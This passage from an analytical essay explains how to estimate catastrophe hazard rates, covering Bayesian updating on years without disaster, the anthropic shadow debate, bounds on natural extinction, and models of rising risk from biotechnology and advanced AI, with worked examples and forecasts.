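To account for the years without a catastrophe, we multiply the weight on each possible rate by the chance of surviving those years at that rate. A civilisation would almost never survive ten years at a rate of one catastrophe a year, but would do so 99% of the time at a rate of 0.1% a year. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore shift the weight toward the lower rates.

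### How survival shifts the weights

As before, let the possible rates λ₁, λ₂ and so on have probabilities w₁, w₂ and so on. By Bayes' rule, the probability of λᵢ after t quiet years is

wᵢ exp(−λᵢt) / [w₁ exp(−λ₁t) + w₂ exp(−λ₂t) + …].

The denominator is the average chance of survival over all the possible rates, and dividing by it makes the new weights add up to one. Averaging the rates with these new weights gives

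E[λ | survival to t] = E[λe^(−λt)] / E[e^(−λt)].

Suppose the rate is either 0.1% or 10% a year, with equal probability, so the mean is 5.05%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% at the lower rate and 37% at the higher one. After ten such years, the probabilities of the two rates are therefore 73% and 27%, and the mean falls to 2.8%.

The estimate falls even though the true rate, whichever it is, has stayed constant. Differentiating the formula shows that, at any moment, the mean falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rate under the current weights. An analyst should therefore revise the estimate faster the less certain they are of the rate, and not at all if they know it exactly.

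Demographers see the same effect in populations. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (Patricio, 2026) uses it to model the fall in death rates after birth. Each child in the model has a random number of hidden vulnerabilities, each of which can kill at the same constant rate. No child's risk from them changes, but the children with the most vulnerabilities tend to die first, so the average risk among the survivors declines. Patricio warns that mortality statistics cannot distinguish this process from one in which each child becomes safer. A falling estimate for civilisation is ambiguous in the same way, so it does not show that the world has become less dangerous.

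For the worked example, assume that the number of capable actors and the yearly chance per actor have stayed the same throughout the quiet period. The formula then gives:

| Quiet years | Mean rate | Median rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.94% | 0.097% |
| 10 | 0.48% | 0.083% |
| 100 | 0.16% | 0.050% |

Ten years without a catastrophe cut the mean to a third of its starting value but lower the median by only a sixth. Nearly all of the change comes from the upper tail. Rates above 21% a year accounted for half of the original mean. They now have a combined probability of about one in 2,500 and account for about 2% of the new mean.

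Updating on the years without a catastrophe largely answers the objection that the mean depends on a tail nobody can defend. Raising the standard deviation of log₁₀ p from 0.8 to 1.0 lifted the original mean to 3.7%, but it lifts the updated mean only from 0.48% to 0.57%, because the record has ruled out most of the very high rates that the wider range added.

The update is valid only if the ranges for N and p don't already reflect the record. An analyst who kept those ranges low because no such pandemic had ever happened would be counting the same evidence twice. The years counted must also be ones in which the danger existed. The centuries before anyone could engineer a virus provide no evidence about how often capable people would cause an engineered pandemic.

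### No events in n years

An analyst without a detailed model can do the same update by hand, using the gamma distribution that we used earlier for counts. Its density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ), and its mean is a/b. Multiplying by exp(−nλ), the chance of n quiet years, changes b to b + n and leaves a alone. The mean after n years without an event is therefore

a/(b + n).

The starting distribution, or prior, acts roughly like a record of *a* events in *b* years, so it takes another *b* years without a catastrophe to halve the starting estimate.

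Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, a quiet period of 81 years. The table shows what four different priors make of it:

| Prior | Mean before | Mean after 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| a = ½, b = 0 | undefined | 0.62% a year |
| a = 1, b = 0 | undefined | 1.23% a year |
| a = 1, b = 20 | 5% a year | 0.99% a year |
| a = 1, b = 1,000 | 0.1% a year | 0.093% a year |

The first two priors are common ways of expressing ignorance. Setting a = 1 gives every rate equal weight at the start, while a = ½ favours rates near zero. Because the mean is proportional to a when b = 0, the two estimates differ by a factor of two however many years pass without a catastrophe. Both priors also leave a wide range, with a 95% upper limit of 2.4% a year for a = ½ and 3.7% for a = 1.

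In the last two rows, someone who started at 5% a year with little confidence ends up at about 1%, close to the estimate from ignorance. Someone who was already fairly confident of a rate around 0.1% hardly changes their estimate, because 81 years without an event is what they expected. The quiet period is good evidence against rates of 5% or 10% a year, but it can't distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%, because 81 quiet years are likely at both rates (92% and 99%).

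### A forecast is not a coin flip

David Johnston argues against the common practice of extending a one-year forecast of nuclear war to a century as though each year were the toss of a biased coin. If a coin's bias is known, even a million heads in a row would not change the odds given for the next toss. But a forecaster who says 1% today might well say less after fifty years without a nuclear war, so the 1% reflects limited knowledge as well as chance.

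To show the size of the error, Johnston compares two models that both start with a 5% risk of nuclear war in the first year. The first treats the rate as known and gives a 0.6% chance of a century without nuclear war. The second updates its estimate after each quiet year and gives a 17% chance. A gamma prior with a = 1 and b = 20 gives nearly the same answer as the second model, since it puts the chance of n quiet years at b/(b + n), which for a century is 20/120. After forty quiet years, the gamma prior's estimate for the following year falls to 1.7%, while the model with a known rate still gives 5%.

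Johnston chose 5% to make the difference easy to see. With more realistic inputs, the coin model gives a 76% chance of nuclear war within a century, and the learning model gives 57%. The risk is still high under the learning model, but the chance of avoiding war is 43% rather than 24%.

The correction also matters when working backwards from a century forecast to today's rate. A 57% risk over a century, spread evenly, comes to 0.84% a year. But a forecaster who expects to learn could reach 57% from a current rate of about 1.4%, the rate at which the coin model gives 76%. Spreading the risk evenly would then understate the current rate by about two fifths.

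Learning makes little difference when the rate is already well established, as it might be for a hazard with many centuries of records. Johnston's model also assumes that the rate is the same in all hundred years. That is doubtful for nuclear war, because arsenals and alliances change. His argument is strongest as a criticism of the coin model, which makes the same assumption and also treats the rate as known.

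### The anthropic shadow

All of these updates treat survival as ordinary evidence. An old worry about this is that nobody can observe their own extinction, so anyone who examines the record will find that humanity has survived so far, whatever the true rate.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this biases estimates of catastrophic risk downward. They call the set of histories that we could not be here to observe the anthropic shadow. In their simplest model, a catastrophe such as the eruption of a supervolcano happens in a given period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Humanity can reach the present without a catastrophe, with probability 1 − P, or after surviving one, with probability PQ. Among the histories that contain observers, the fraction with a catastrophe in that period is therefore

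PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 1/11, or about 9%. The true probability is 5.5 times as high, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that an estimate based on the past would be too low by that factor. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. They infer that the historical record should give us no confidence about events that are certain to extinguish humanity.

Ćirković and colleagues focus mainly on natural hazards. For example, we could never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck in the past million years, because the impact would have wiped out our ancestors. They recommend using evidence that does not depend on our survival, such as astronomers' counts of objects near the Earth.

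Under this model, the effect on the worked example is small. A pandemic that killed 10% of humanity would leave 90% alive to record it. Even if we set Q at 0.9, treating each person's chance of survival as the chance that any observer exists, the factor could not exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The anthropic shadow is a serious problem only for estimates of extinction or near-extinction.

### Why the bias cancels out

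Even for extinction, Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the record is a fair guide. The central step is easy to see if we write out the probability of a whole history. Suppose there have been n periods, with eruptions in k of them, and that life survived every eruption. For a given value of P, the probability of this exact sequence is

P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k.

The last factor, the chance that none of the eruptions was fatal, does not contain P. It therefore multiplies the weight on every value of P equally and cancels when we rescale the weights. This leaves the formula for a coin that landed heads k times in n tosses, so the estimate for P is close to the observed frequency k/n if the record is long.

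The factor of 5.5 applies when we already know P. If P is one half, we should expect to find eruptions in only about one in eleven past periods, because histories with more eruptions rarely produce observers. That doesn't mean someone who finds eruptions in one period out of eleven should conclude that P is one half. With Q = 0.1, life would have had only a 0.14% chance of lasting eleven periods if P were one half, compared with 39% if P were 1/11. A history in which life survives eleven periods with one eruption is 72 times as likely if P is 1/11 as if P is one half.

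Thomas calls the mistake base-rate neglect. Our long survival is evidence that potentially fatal events are rare. Given that we survived, the frequency we observe suggests that the true rate is somewhat higher. These two effects cancel, but the argument for the anthropic shadow includes only the second.

The worry gets much of its appeal from comparisons with biased samples, but an observation can be evidence even if we could not have observed anything else. If a net has six-inch holes, a catch without small fish is no evidence that the pond has none. If we also know that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, however, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small fish, even though the net could not have caught any. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes the same point with Russian roulette. A player who picks up one of two guns, without knowing which is safer, can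 only find out the result by surviving, but surviving is still evidence of having picked the safer gun.

To test whether our own existence affects what we can infer from Earth's survival, Thomas imagines a Martian, Jill, whose planet has no risk of extinction. Jill studies Earth's history and could have discovered that life there had ended, so nobody would object to her using its survival as evidence. Jack, on Earth, knows the same history and facts about how eruptions work. The only thing he knows that she doesn't is that he is Jack. If that fact has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt, Jack should reach the same estimate as Jill.

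This argument relies on a disputed principle about how to reason from one's own position in the world, as Thomas acknowledges. Under one of the two main rules philosophers use, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist, and under the other, the self-indication assumption, from all those who might have existed. Jessica Taylor's essay *SSA rejects anthropic shadow too* argues that survival is evidence of safety under both.

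An example from the discussion of her essay illustrates the dispute. Suppose a universe has 100 inhabited planets, and each goes through a cold war. In a dangerous universe, 99 destroy themselves, and in a safe one only 10 do. We start with even odds between the two and find ourselves alive after our own cold war. Under the self-indication assumption, the odds become 90 to 1 in favour of the safe universe, because it has 90 surviving planets instead of one. Under the self-sampling assumption, they become about 48 to 1 if each surviving planet has as many people after its cold war as before it.

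The shadow returns in full if we sample only from people who live after a cold war. Everyone in that group has survived in either universe, so their survival is no evidence about which universe they are in, and the odds stay even. Taylor considers this an odd group to choose, because someone who used it would ignore survival of the last cold war but treat survival of the next one as evidence. Her objection seems right, and the shadow then depends on a choice that few people would make for any other reason. The 48 to 1 result shows that the size of the update can depend on the rule when there are many worlds, though in this example the evidence still strongly favors safety.

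### Earth's formation date

Before this debate, others had tried to avoid the anthropic shadow by finding evidence that did not depend on our survival. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, asked how often natural events destroy or permanently sterilise planets. They argued that four billion years of life on Earth could not settle this, because the average cosmic neighbourhood might be sterilised every 10,000 years and ours might have been very lucky.

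Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes were frequent, regions of space would rarely stay intact that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They took an estimate of when habitable planets form and multiplied it by exp(−t/τ), the chance that a region survives until time t if catastrophes come every τ years on average. They then calculated how small τ could be before a planet forming as late as ours became too improbable. The lower limit was 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence and 1.1 billion at 99.9%, so they put the rate at no more than about one catastrophe per billion years.

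In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, the physicist Adrian Kent objects that the formation date generally carries no such information. He points out that at a constant catastrophe rate, a planet's chance of lasting 4.6 billion years after it forms is the same whether it forms early or late. Frequent catastrophes would destroy the same fraction of early and late planets, so they would not change the formation dates that observers find for their planets. Multiplying by exp(−t/τ) from the Big Bang onward makes sense only if a catastrophe can also prevent a planet from forming, which an asteroid impact can't do.

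Kent's objection is right for most of the catastrophes on Tegmark and Bostrom's list, but it has less force against vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Vacuum decay would prevent later planets from forming in the region it had swept. Tegmark and Bostrom also needed their argument most for this catastrophe, because they had direct evidence about several of the others. For example, none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole.

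They also put an upper limit of one in a trillion a year on the risk that a particle accelerator destroys the Earth. They assumed that natural collisions trigger such disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do. Kent replies that under the most conservative assumptions in the safety report they cite, the ratio is only ten. He also doubts that one in a trillion is reassuringly small when the loss would include everyone alive and all future generations.

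If Thomas is right, the absence of vacuum decay in our region for 13.7 billion years is itself evidence, so there was no need to use formation dates. Using that absence directly raises the 95% limit on τ from 2.5 to about 4.5 billion years. Neither calculation can be used to estimate the risk from engineered pathogens or nuclear war. Tegmark and Bostrom state that their limits do not generally apply to disasters that become possible only with new technology.

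### The bound on natural extinction

Humanity's age puts an upper limit on the likely rate of extinction from all natural causes combined, including ones nobody has identified. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the same survival factor as above, exp(−μt), where μ is the yearly extinction rate and t is the age of our species, at least 200,000 years. At a rate of one in 87,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long is about 10%, so they consider higher rates unlikely. At one in 14,000, the chance is about one in a million, so they consider higher rates almost impossible. The tighter limit of one in 870,000 comes from counting the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared.

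These statements describe how well each rate explains our survival. A full estimate would also need a prior, but the record is so long that only a prior that strongly favoured high rates would make much difference.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked whether the anthropic shadow could have distorted the result. They assumed that humans must pass a further step, such as language or science, before they can study their own past. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, correcting for it multiplies the one-in-14,000 limit by at most 1.2, however slow the step. The correction is small because our history is long. If humans usually died out within a thousand years, the few who reached science would do so unusually early and would find only a short history behind them.

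The correction becomes severe only if the step takes a fixed time close to 200,000 years. Every species of observers would then find that it had survived at least that long, however high the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible, because it assumes that a species can be extremely lucky in surviving but can't be lucky enough to develop early. Some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

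Thomas thinks that even their modest correction is a mistake. It takes for granted that humans survived long enough to become observers, but that survival is part of the evidence. When he includes everything we know about the timing, he gets the original factor exp(−μt) again. The fossil record independently supports the limits, since they are consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals and with how long other human species lasted.

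The bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over the period, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show how easily a new danger could exceed it. The extinction risk in 1962 would have been more than four times their most cautious yearly limit even if the chance of nuclear war was at the lower end of Kennedy's odds and only one such war in a thousand caused extinction.

The bound still constrains partly natural dangers a little. A new disease that might once have died out in a single valley can now spread by plane. But anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from natural disease at one in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the danger at least 14 times, or 870 times under the tightest limit.

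For purely technological dangers, we can apply the same method to a much shorter record. Eighty-one years without nuclear war make rates above 2.8% a year unlikely, by the same standard that gave an upper limit of one in 87,000 a year for natural extinction. Ten years in which capable actors could have released an engineered pandemic, but didn't, make only rates above 23% a year unlikely. If the number of capable actors has been growing, even that limit is too low for today's rate, because most of those years were safer than the present one.

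## When the rate rises with technology

Technology can raise both inputs of the worked example. Cheaper equipment and better software let more people engineer a virus, which raises N, and may also make each attempt more likely to succeed, which raises p. If N doubles every two years and p stays the same, the hazard rate also doubles every two years. Today's rate is still N·p, using the present values of N and p. But past years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence about today's rate, because the rate was lower then. The risk over the next twenty years is also much higher than it would be if the rate stayed at today's level.

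### A rate that keeps doubling

Suppose the hazard rate grows by the same proportion every year:

λ(t) = λ₀e^(gt),

where λ₀ is today's rate and g is the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2/g, so a rate that doubles every two years has g = 0.347 a year. When we multiply two factors, their growth rates add. If N and p each doubled every two years, the hazard rate would double every year.

The cumulative hazard is the area under this curve from now until time T:

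H(T) = ∫₀ᵀ λ₀e^(gt) dt = λ₀(e^(gT) − 1)/g.

The cumulative risk is 1 − exp(−H(T)). To find when it reaches a given probability P, we set H(T) equal to −ln(1 − P) and solve for T:

T = (1/g) × ln[1 − (g/λ₀) × ln(1 − P)].

The table shows how many years this takes for three hazard rates.

| Cumulative risk | 0.1% a year, constant | 0.1% a year, doubling every two years | 0.01% a year, doubling every two years |
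|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51 | 8.5 | 15.0 |
| 10% | 105 | 10.5 | 17.0 |
| 50% | 693 | 15.8 | 22.5 |
| 95% | 2,996 | 20.0 | 26.7 |

If the hazard rate doubles every two years, the cumulative risk rises from 5% to 95% in about 12 years. At a constant rate of 0.1% per year, the same rise takes almost 3,000 years.

Growth also makes the dates less sensitive to errors in today's rate. If a constant rate is ten times lower than we thought, every date is ten times further away. If the rate doubles every two years, the same error moves the dates by at most 6.6 years, because the rate grows tenfold in that time (ln 10/g). Errors in the growth rate matter more. Starting from 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk reaches 50% after 8.9 years if the rate doubles every year, and after 27.7 years if it doubles every four years.

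An analyst who wants to know when the risk will become large should therefore put most of their effort into estimating g. The chance of a catastrophe in the coming year still depends mostly on λ₀, to which it is nearly proportional.

### How much of the past still counts

If the rate is λ today and has been growing at rate g, it was λe^(−gs) a total of s years ago. The cumulative hazard over the past T years is therefore

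λ × (1 − e^(−gT))/g.

At a constant rate, the expected number of catastrophes would have been λ × T. The factor (1 − e^(−gT))/g is therefore the effective length of the record, the number of years at today's rate that would be equally good evidence. It can never exceed 1/g, which is 2.9 years if the rate doubles every two years. In that case, ten years without a catastrophe count as 2.8 years, and a thousand would count as 2.9.

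In the worked example, ten years without a catastrophe lowered the mean estimate from 1.42% to 0.48% a year, assuming a constant rate. If the rate has been doubling every two years, the same record lowers the mean estimate of today's rate only to 0.74%. By the standard used earlier, the record makes rates above 23% a year unlikely if the rate is constant, but only rates above 82% if it has been doubling.

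The difference is larger for the future, because if the rate doubles every two years, the next ten years carry as much hazard as 89 years at today's rate. After ten years without a catastrophe, the worked example gives a 22% chance of one in the next ten years with this growth, and 4% with a constant rate.

An analyst who starts from ignorance can learn very little from quiet years when the rate is growing quickly. With the gamma prior that has a = ½ and b = 0, the estimate for today's rate is ½ divided by the effective length of the record, or about 17% a year, and it stays there however many quiet years follow. That figure reflects the prior and the growth rate, and hardly any evidence about pandemics. In such cases, the estimate therefore depends mostly on the ranges for N and p. Much more of the 81-year record still counts for nuclear war, because the arsenals grew quickly but later shrank.

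### The "dangerous decade"

Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, added exponential growth to Sotos's model, in which the number of actors is constant. Their paper is an unfinished draft with the writers' queries still in the text. They argue that dangerous technologies become both cheaper, so more people can obtain them, and more powerful, so each person can do more harm. They assume that capabilities in biotechnology and AI double about every two years, as computing power has. On this view, the accumulated probability of catastrophe goes from negligible to overwhelming within a "dangerous decade", which could begin as early as the 2020s.

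Their main illustration starts with a single actor who has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The number of actors then grows as e^(0.5t), and they calculate the cumulative risk as

1 − (1 − p)^(t × e^(0.5t)).

This gives about 1.5% after 10 years, 14% after 14, 76% after 18 and 99% after 20.

The exponent should be the total number of actor-years, which is the sum of every actor's years of exposure. After ten years there are 148 actors, and the formula multiplies them by ten years to get 1,484 actor-years. But most of those actors arrived recently. Adding up the number present at each moment gives only 295 actor-years, and the risk after ten years is 0.3%. The draft also contains a correct version, which multiplies together the chances of getting through each year. Beside it is a question about why one can't substitute the growing number of actors into the formula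 for a constant number. That substitution would treat everyone present at the end as having been there from the start.

The second error is that the draft describes the doubling time as two years, although a quantity that grows as e^(0.5t) doubles every 1.4 years. Correcting both errors lowers the risk after ten years to 0.09% and lengthens the time it takes to reach 50% from 16.7 to 29.1 years.

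With the corrections, the risk still climbs from low to high in about a decade. It goes from 5% to 95% in about 7 years under the draft's formula, 8 with the correct sum, and 12 if the doubling time is also set to two years. Shovelain and Turchin are also right that a tenfold change in p moves the curve by only about five years at their growth rate. But their starting date is unsupported, because they chose the initial number of actors and the chance per actor only for illustration.

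The hazard rate may also rise as a technology gets cheaper and more people can afford it. Because wealth is unequally distributed, halving the price could bring the technology within reach of about three times as many people. If prices halved every two years, the number of people able to buy it would then double about every 15 months. The number with access would grow more slowly if access also depends on skill, as it does in biology.

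The draft also lets p itself grow, with an accelerating growth rate. In its example, the cumulative risk goes from 2% to near certainty in less than a year, and p passes 100% during the third year. The draft raises the question of how to stop this but doesn't answer it. Because the assumption breaks down within three years, it is a poor guide to risk over a decade.

Even steady growth may not last long enough to complete the curve. If capable actors could come only from Righetti's 150,000 or so holders of doctorates in laboratory biology, the 1,000 in the worked example would grow to include all of them after 14 or 15 years of doubling, and growth would then have to slow. Shovelain and Turchin mention that a smaller catastrophe could also halt technological progress before a larger one becomes possible. According to the introductory note published with their draft, work on it had stopped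 in 2018. The note gave more weight to AI and drone warfare than to other dangers, but still endorsed the idea of very rapid growth in accumulated risk.

### A step up in risk

In Clancy's model, science at some point makes engineered viruses available to small groups as weapons, and the yearly risk jumps to a higher level. He calls the period that follows the "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

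In a step model, only quiet years after the jump are evidence about the new rate, and they count in full. To estimate today's rate, we need the probability that the jump has already happened. Suppose the rate is 0.02% a year before the jump and 0.2% after it, and there is a 30% chance that we are past it. The estimate for today's rate is then 0.3 × 0.2% + 0.7 × 0.02%, or 0.074% a year.

Clancy looked for such a step in the Persuasion Tournament's forecasts of pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity. His conversion to yearly risks differs slightly from the one used earlier:

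| | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Engineered, experts | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| Other pathogens, superforecasters | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Other pathogens, experts | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.07% |

Both groups expect the risk from engineered pathogens to rise after 2030, and faster than the risk from other pathogens. Clancy calls this weak evidence for a time of perils, because only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity and most of the changes are small compared with the spread of answers.

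These forecasts also imply much slower growth than Shovelain and Turchin assumed. The midpoints of the first two periods are about 14 years apart. Over that time, the experts' rate nearly doubles and the superforecasters' rises by half, which corresponds to doubling times of roughly 15 and 24 years. A rate that doubled every two years would rise 128-fold. The forecasters may have been too cautious, since they answered in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. But a two-year doubling time for pandemic risk is still far shorter than either group's forecasts imply.

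Clancy's own model uses the extra yearly chance that any given person dies in a biological catastrophe, rather than the hazard rate of the catastrophe itself. He infers values from 0.002% to 0.04%, with the superforecasters at the lower end and the experts at the upper. A 0.04% yearly chance of dying could come from a 0.4% yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, or from a 4% yearly chance of one that kills a hundredth.

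### A rate that rises and then falls

The forecasters expect the risk to decline after 2050, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason why it might. In their model, the level of technology A determines how much people could consume. Society consumes a fraction x of that amount and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for systems that detect pandemics. The hazard rate is

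λ = k × A^α × x^β,

where k is a constant. If x stays the same, a 1% improvement in technology raises the hazard rate by about α%. They assume that β is greater than α, so a society that kept its consumption constant and spent all further growth on safety could lower the rate.

A planner then chooses x to balance present consumption against the risk of losing the future. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a great deal to them, so the planner sets x to 1 and the hazard rate rises with technology. As they become richer, extra consumption matters less and they would lose more in a catastrophe. At some point the planner starts giving up consumption for safety, and the rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this path an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists have proposed for pollution.

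There is a chance of lasting survival only if the hazard rate falls quickly enough for the total area under its curve to be finite. If the rate eventually falls only in proportion to 1/t, for example, the area grows without limit and catastrophe is certain in the end. In the model, the rate falls quickly enough only if the value of extra consumption declines fast enough as people grow richer.

In their simulation, the hazard rate today is 0.1% a year. It grows by 2% a year until about 2049 and then declines, which leaves a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. They chose the starting rate to match a well-known figure used in climate economics, and the date of the peak partly to make the graph clear, so neither is an estimate. A rate that grows by 2% a year doubles every 35 years. At that growth rate, the 75 years from the start of the simulation in 1949 to 2024 still carry as much total risk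 as 39 years at today's rate.

Only about three percentage points of the 35% risk in this simulation come before the peak. The rate rises at 2% a year but in the long run falls at only 0.4% a year, so the decline lasts much longer than the rise. Someone who expects a Kuznets curve may still have good reason to expect most of the danger after the peak.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, doubts that the risk will fall enough. He was responding to Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, which he considered probably the best argument for a temporary time of perils. In that model, consumption created the danger. Thorstad objected that most people who consider the risk high worry about technologies such as machine learning and virus engineering, which could advance even if consumption did not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner made technology the source of danger in their newer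 model, and they believe it withstands his criticism.

His other doubts also apply to the newer model. Spending on safety can create new dangers. For example, someone could use technology for deflecting asteroids to steer one toward the Earth. Governments may also spend far less on safety than the planner in the model would. Every country benefits when another pays to prevent a global catastrophe, so each has a reason to let others pay, and short election cycles discourage spending on distant benefits. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting enough policy failure could overturn their results. They cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, although they think it leaves out many relevant costs, such as the consumption people forgo because of safety rules.

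Thorstad also rejects two other reasons for expecting safety. Some hope that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting as a single community. He replies that if a country with 5% of the world's population cared about everyone, its reason to prevent catastrophes would become at most twenty times stronger, far too little to produce the fall in risk the argument needs. Others hope that settling other planets will protect humanity. He points out that this would mainly help against natural disasters, a risk Ord puts at only one in 10,000 over the next century. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the time of perils by managing the risks itself.

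This dispute matters for a forecast covering a century, but it barely affects the estimate of today's rate, because both sides can accept that the rate is rising now. An analyst who assumes the rate will fall after 2050 needs evidence that people will pay for safety, which an economic model of an ideal planner cannot provide.

A rising hazard rate does not show that slowing technology would make humanity safer. If existing technology is dangerous, stopping progress prolongs exposure to it. In a December 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive.

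### Choosing a growth rate for AI

Measured AI capabilities have been doubling much faster than every two years. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time of this measure at 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months since 2019. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) gave 4.2 months for a stricter version based on tasks that models complete 80% of the time. METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the latest part of the trend is uncertain.

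If the hazard rate also doubled every 4.2 months, a rate of 0.1% a year today would lead to a 50% cumulative risk in 3.6 years. A past record of any length would count as at most six months at today's rate. But there is no evidence that the hazard rate follows task length so closely. Suppose each 1% increase in capability raises the hazard rate by ε%, much as each 1% increase in technology in general raises it by α%. The doubling time for the hazard rate is then the doubling time for capability divided by ε. If ε were 0.2 and capability doubled every 4.2 months, the hazard rate would double every 21 months. Nobody has measured ε, and it probably changes as capabilities grow.

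According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), AI could make an attack more likely by raising the chance of success at individual steps, increasing the number of attempts in a given time, helping less skilled people take part, or coordinating different stages. If AI raises the chance of completing a step from 50% to 100%, it doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but further progress on that step adds nothing. If the step was previously almost impossible, a small gain in capability could raise the hazard rate a hundredfold. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, AI matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory test raised the experts' median estimate for a large epidemic fivefold. This is a single jump, so it gives little information about a steady doubling time.

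Better protection can also offset better capabilities. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the danger of losing control of AI, in slightly simplified notation, as

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−K).

Here h is the state risk from having the current models in the world, k is the extra danger from each unit of progress, v is the speed of progress, and K is the stock of safety knowledge. Both h and k rise with capability. Adding ln 2 to K halves the hazard rate, so if safety research keeps pace, the rate can stay constant as AI becomes more capable. A pause in development sets v to zero, but the state risk h from existing models remains.

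In Gan's scenario, the hazard rate rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month over the 18 months between AI fully automating software engineering and AI outperforming the best human experts at virtually everything. About three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. The scenario's 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a forecasting group's worked example, and Gan notes that other forecasts are much lower. The numbers are what those judgements would imply, not estimates.

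The scenario shows why fitting a steady growth rate to two points can mislead. An exponential curve with the same starting and final rates would give a 98% chance of catastrophe, because it rises earlier. Even if we knew the correct rates at both ends, the total risk would still be uncertain.

An analyst should give the growth rate a range, as with N and p, and average the resulting risks. Averaging the growth rates first gives the wrong answer. Suppose today's rate is 0.1% a year and its doubling time is either two years or fifteen, with equal probability. The cumulative risk after twenty years is 94.8% in the first case and 3.2% in the second, so the average is 49%. Using the average of the two growth rates would give only 22%.

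Growth in the hazard rate matters for estimating its current value mainly because older estimates go out of date. A year-old estimate needs multiplying by about 1.4 if the rate doubles every two years, and by about seven if it doubles every 4.2 months. When the evidence fits both growth rates, collecting newer evidence is safer than applying either factor.

### From arrival dates to a hazard rate

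A smooth growth rate works well for modeling misuse by a growing number of people. It works less well for a transition to advanced AI, because most of the danger may come with one change whose date is uncertain. In that case, an analyst can start from a probability distribution for the date.

Let F(t) be the probability that the transition has happened by time t, f(t) its rate of increase, and c the chance that the transition causes a catastrophe. If the catastrophe, when there is one, happens as soon as the transition does, then

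S(t) = 1 − c × F(t), and λ(t) = c × f(t) / (1 − c × F(t)).

If the transition has not happened yet, F(0) = 0, and the current hazard rate is c × f(0), where c is the chance that the transition goes badly and f(0) is its chance per year of happening now. The cumulative risk cannot exceed c.

The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 80% by 2100. If such AI has not yet arrived, its chance of arriving in a given year therefore averages about 2.1% until 2050 and about 2.2% from then until 2100.

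If c is 10%, the cumulative risk from this transition is 4% by 2050, an average hazard rate of about 0.17% a year. That is less than a tenth of 2.1% because the danger ends once the transition has gone well. By 2100 the cumulative risk is 8%, whereas a constant rate of 0.17% would give about 12%. The 10% is only an illustration. Ord's one in ten for unaligned AI would be the wrong value for c, because it is the chance of a catastrophe within a century and already allows for the chance that the transition comes later.

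The AI Futures Project, whose worked example Gan used, gives much earlier dates for a different milestone in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. A later update shortened the group's timelines slightly again.

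Automating software engineering is not itself the catastrophe, so we add the 18 months from Gan's scenario to Kokotajlo's median. AI that dominates the best human experts would then arrive around the start of 2030. At a constant rate, a 50% chance of arrival by that date means about 21% a year, ten times the rate from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. With c at 10%, the average hazard rate until then would be about 1.6% a year.

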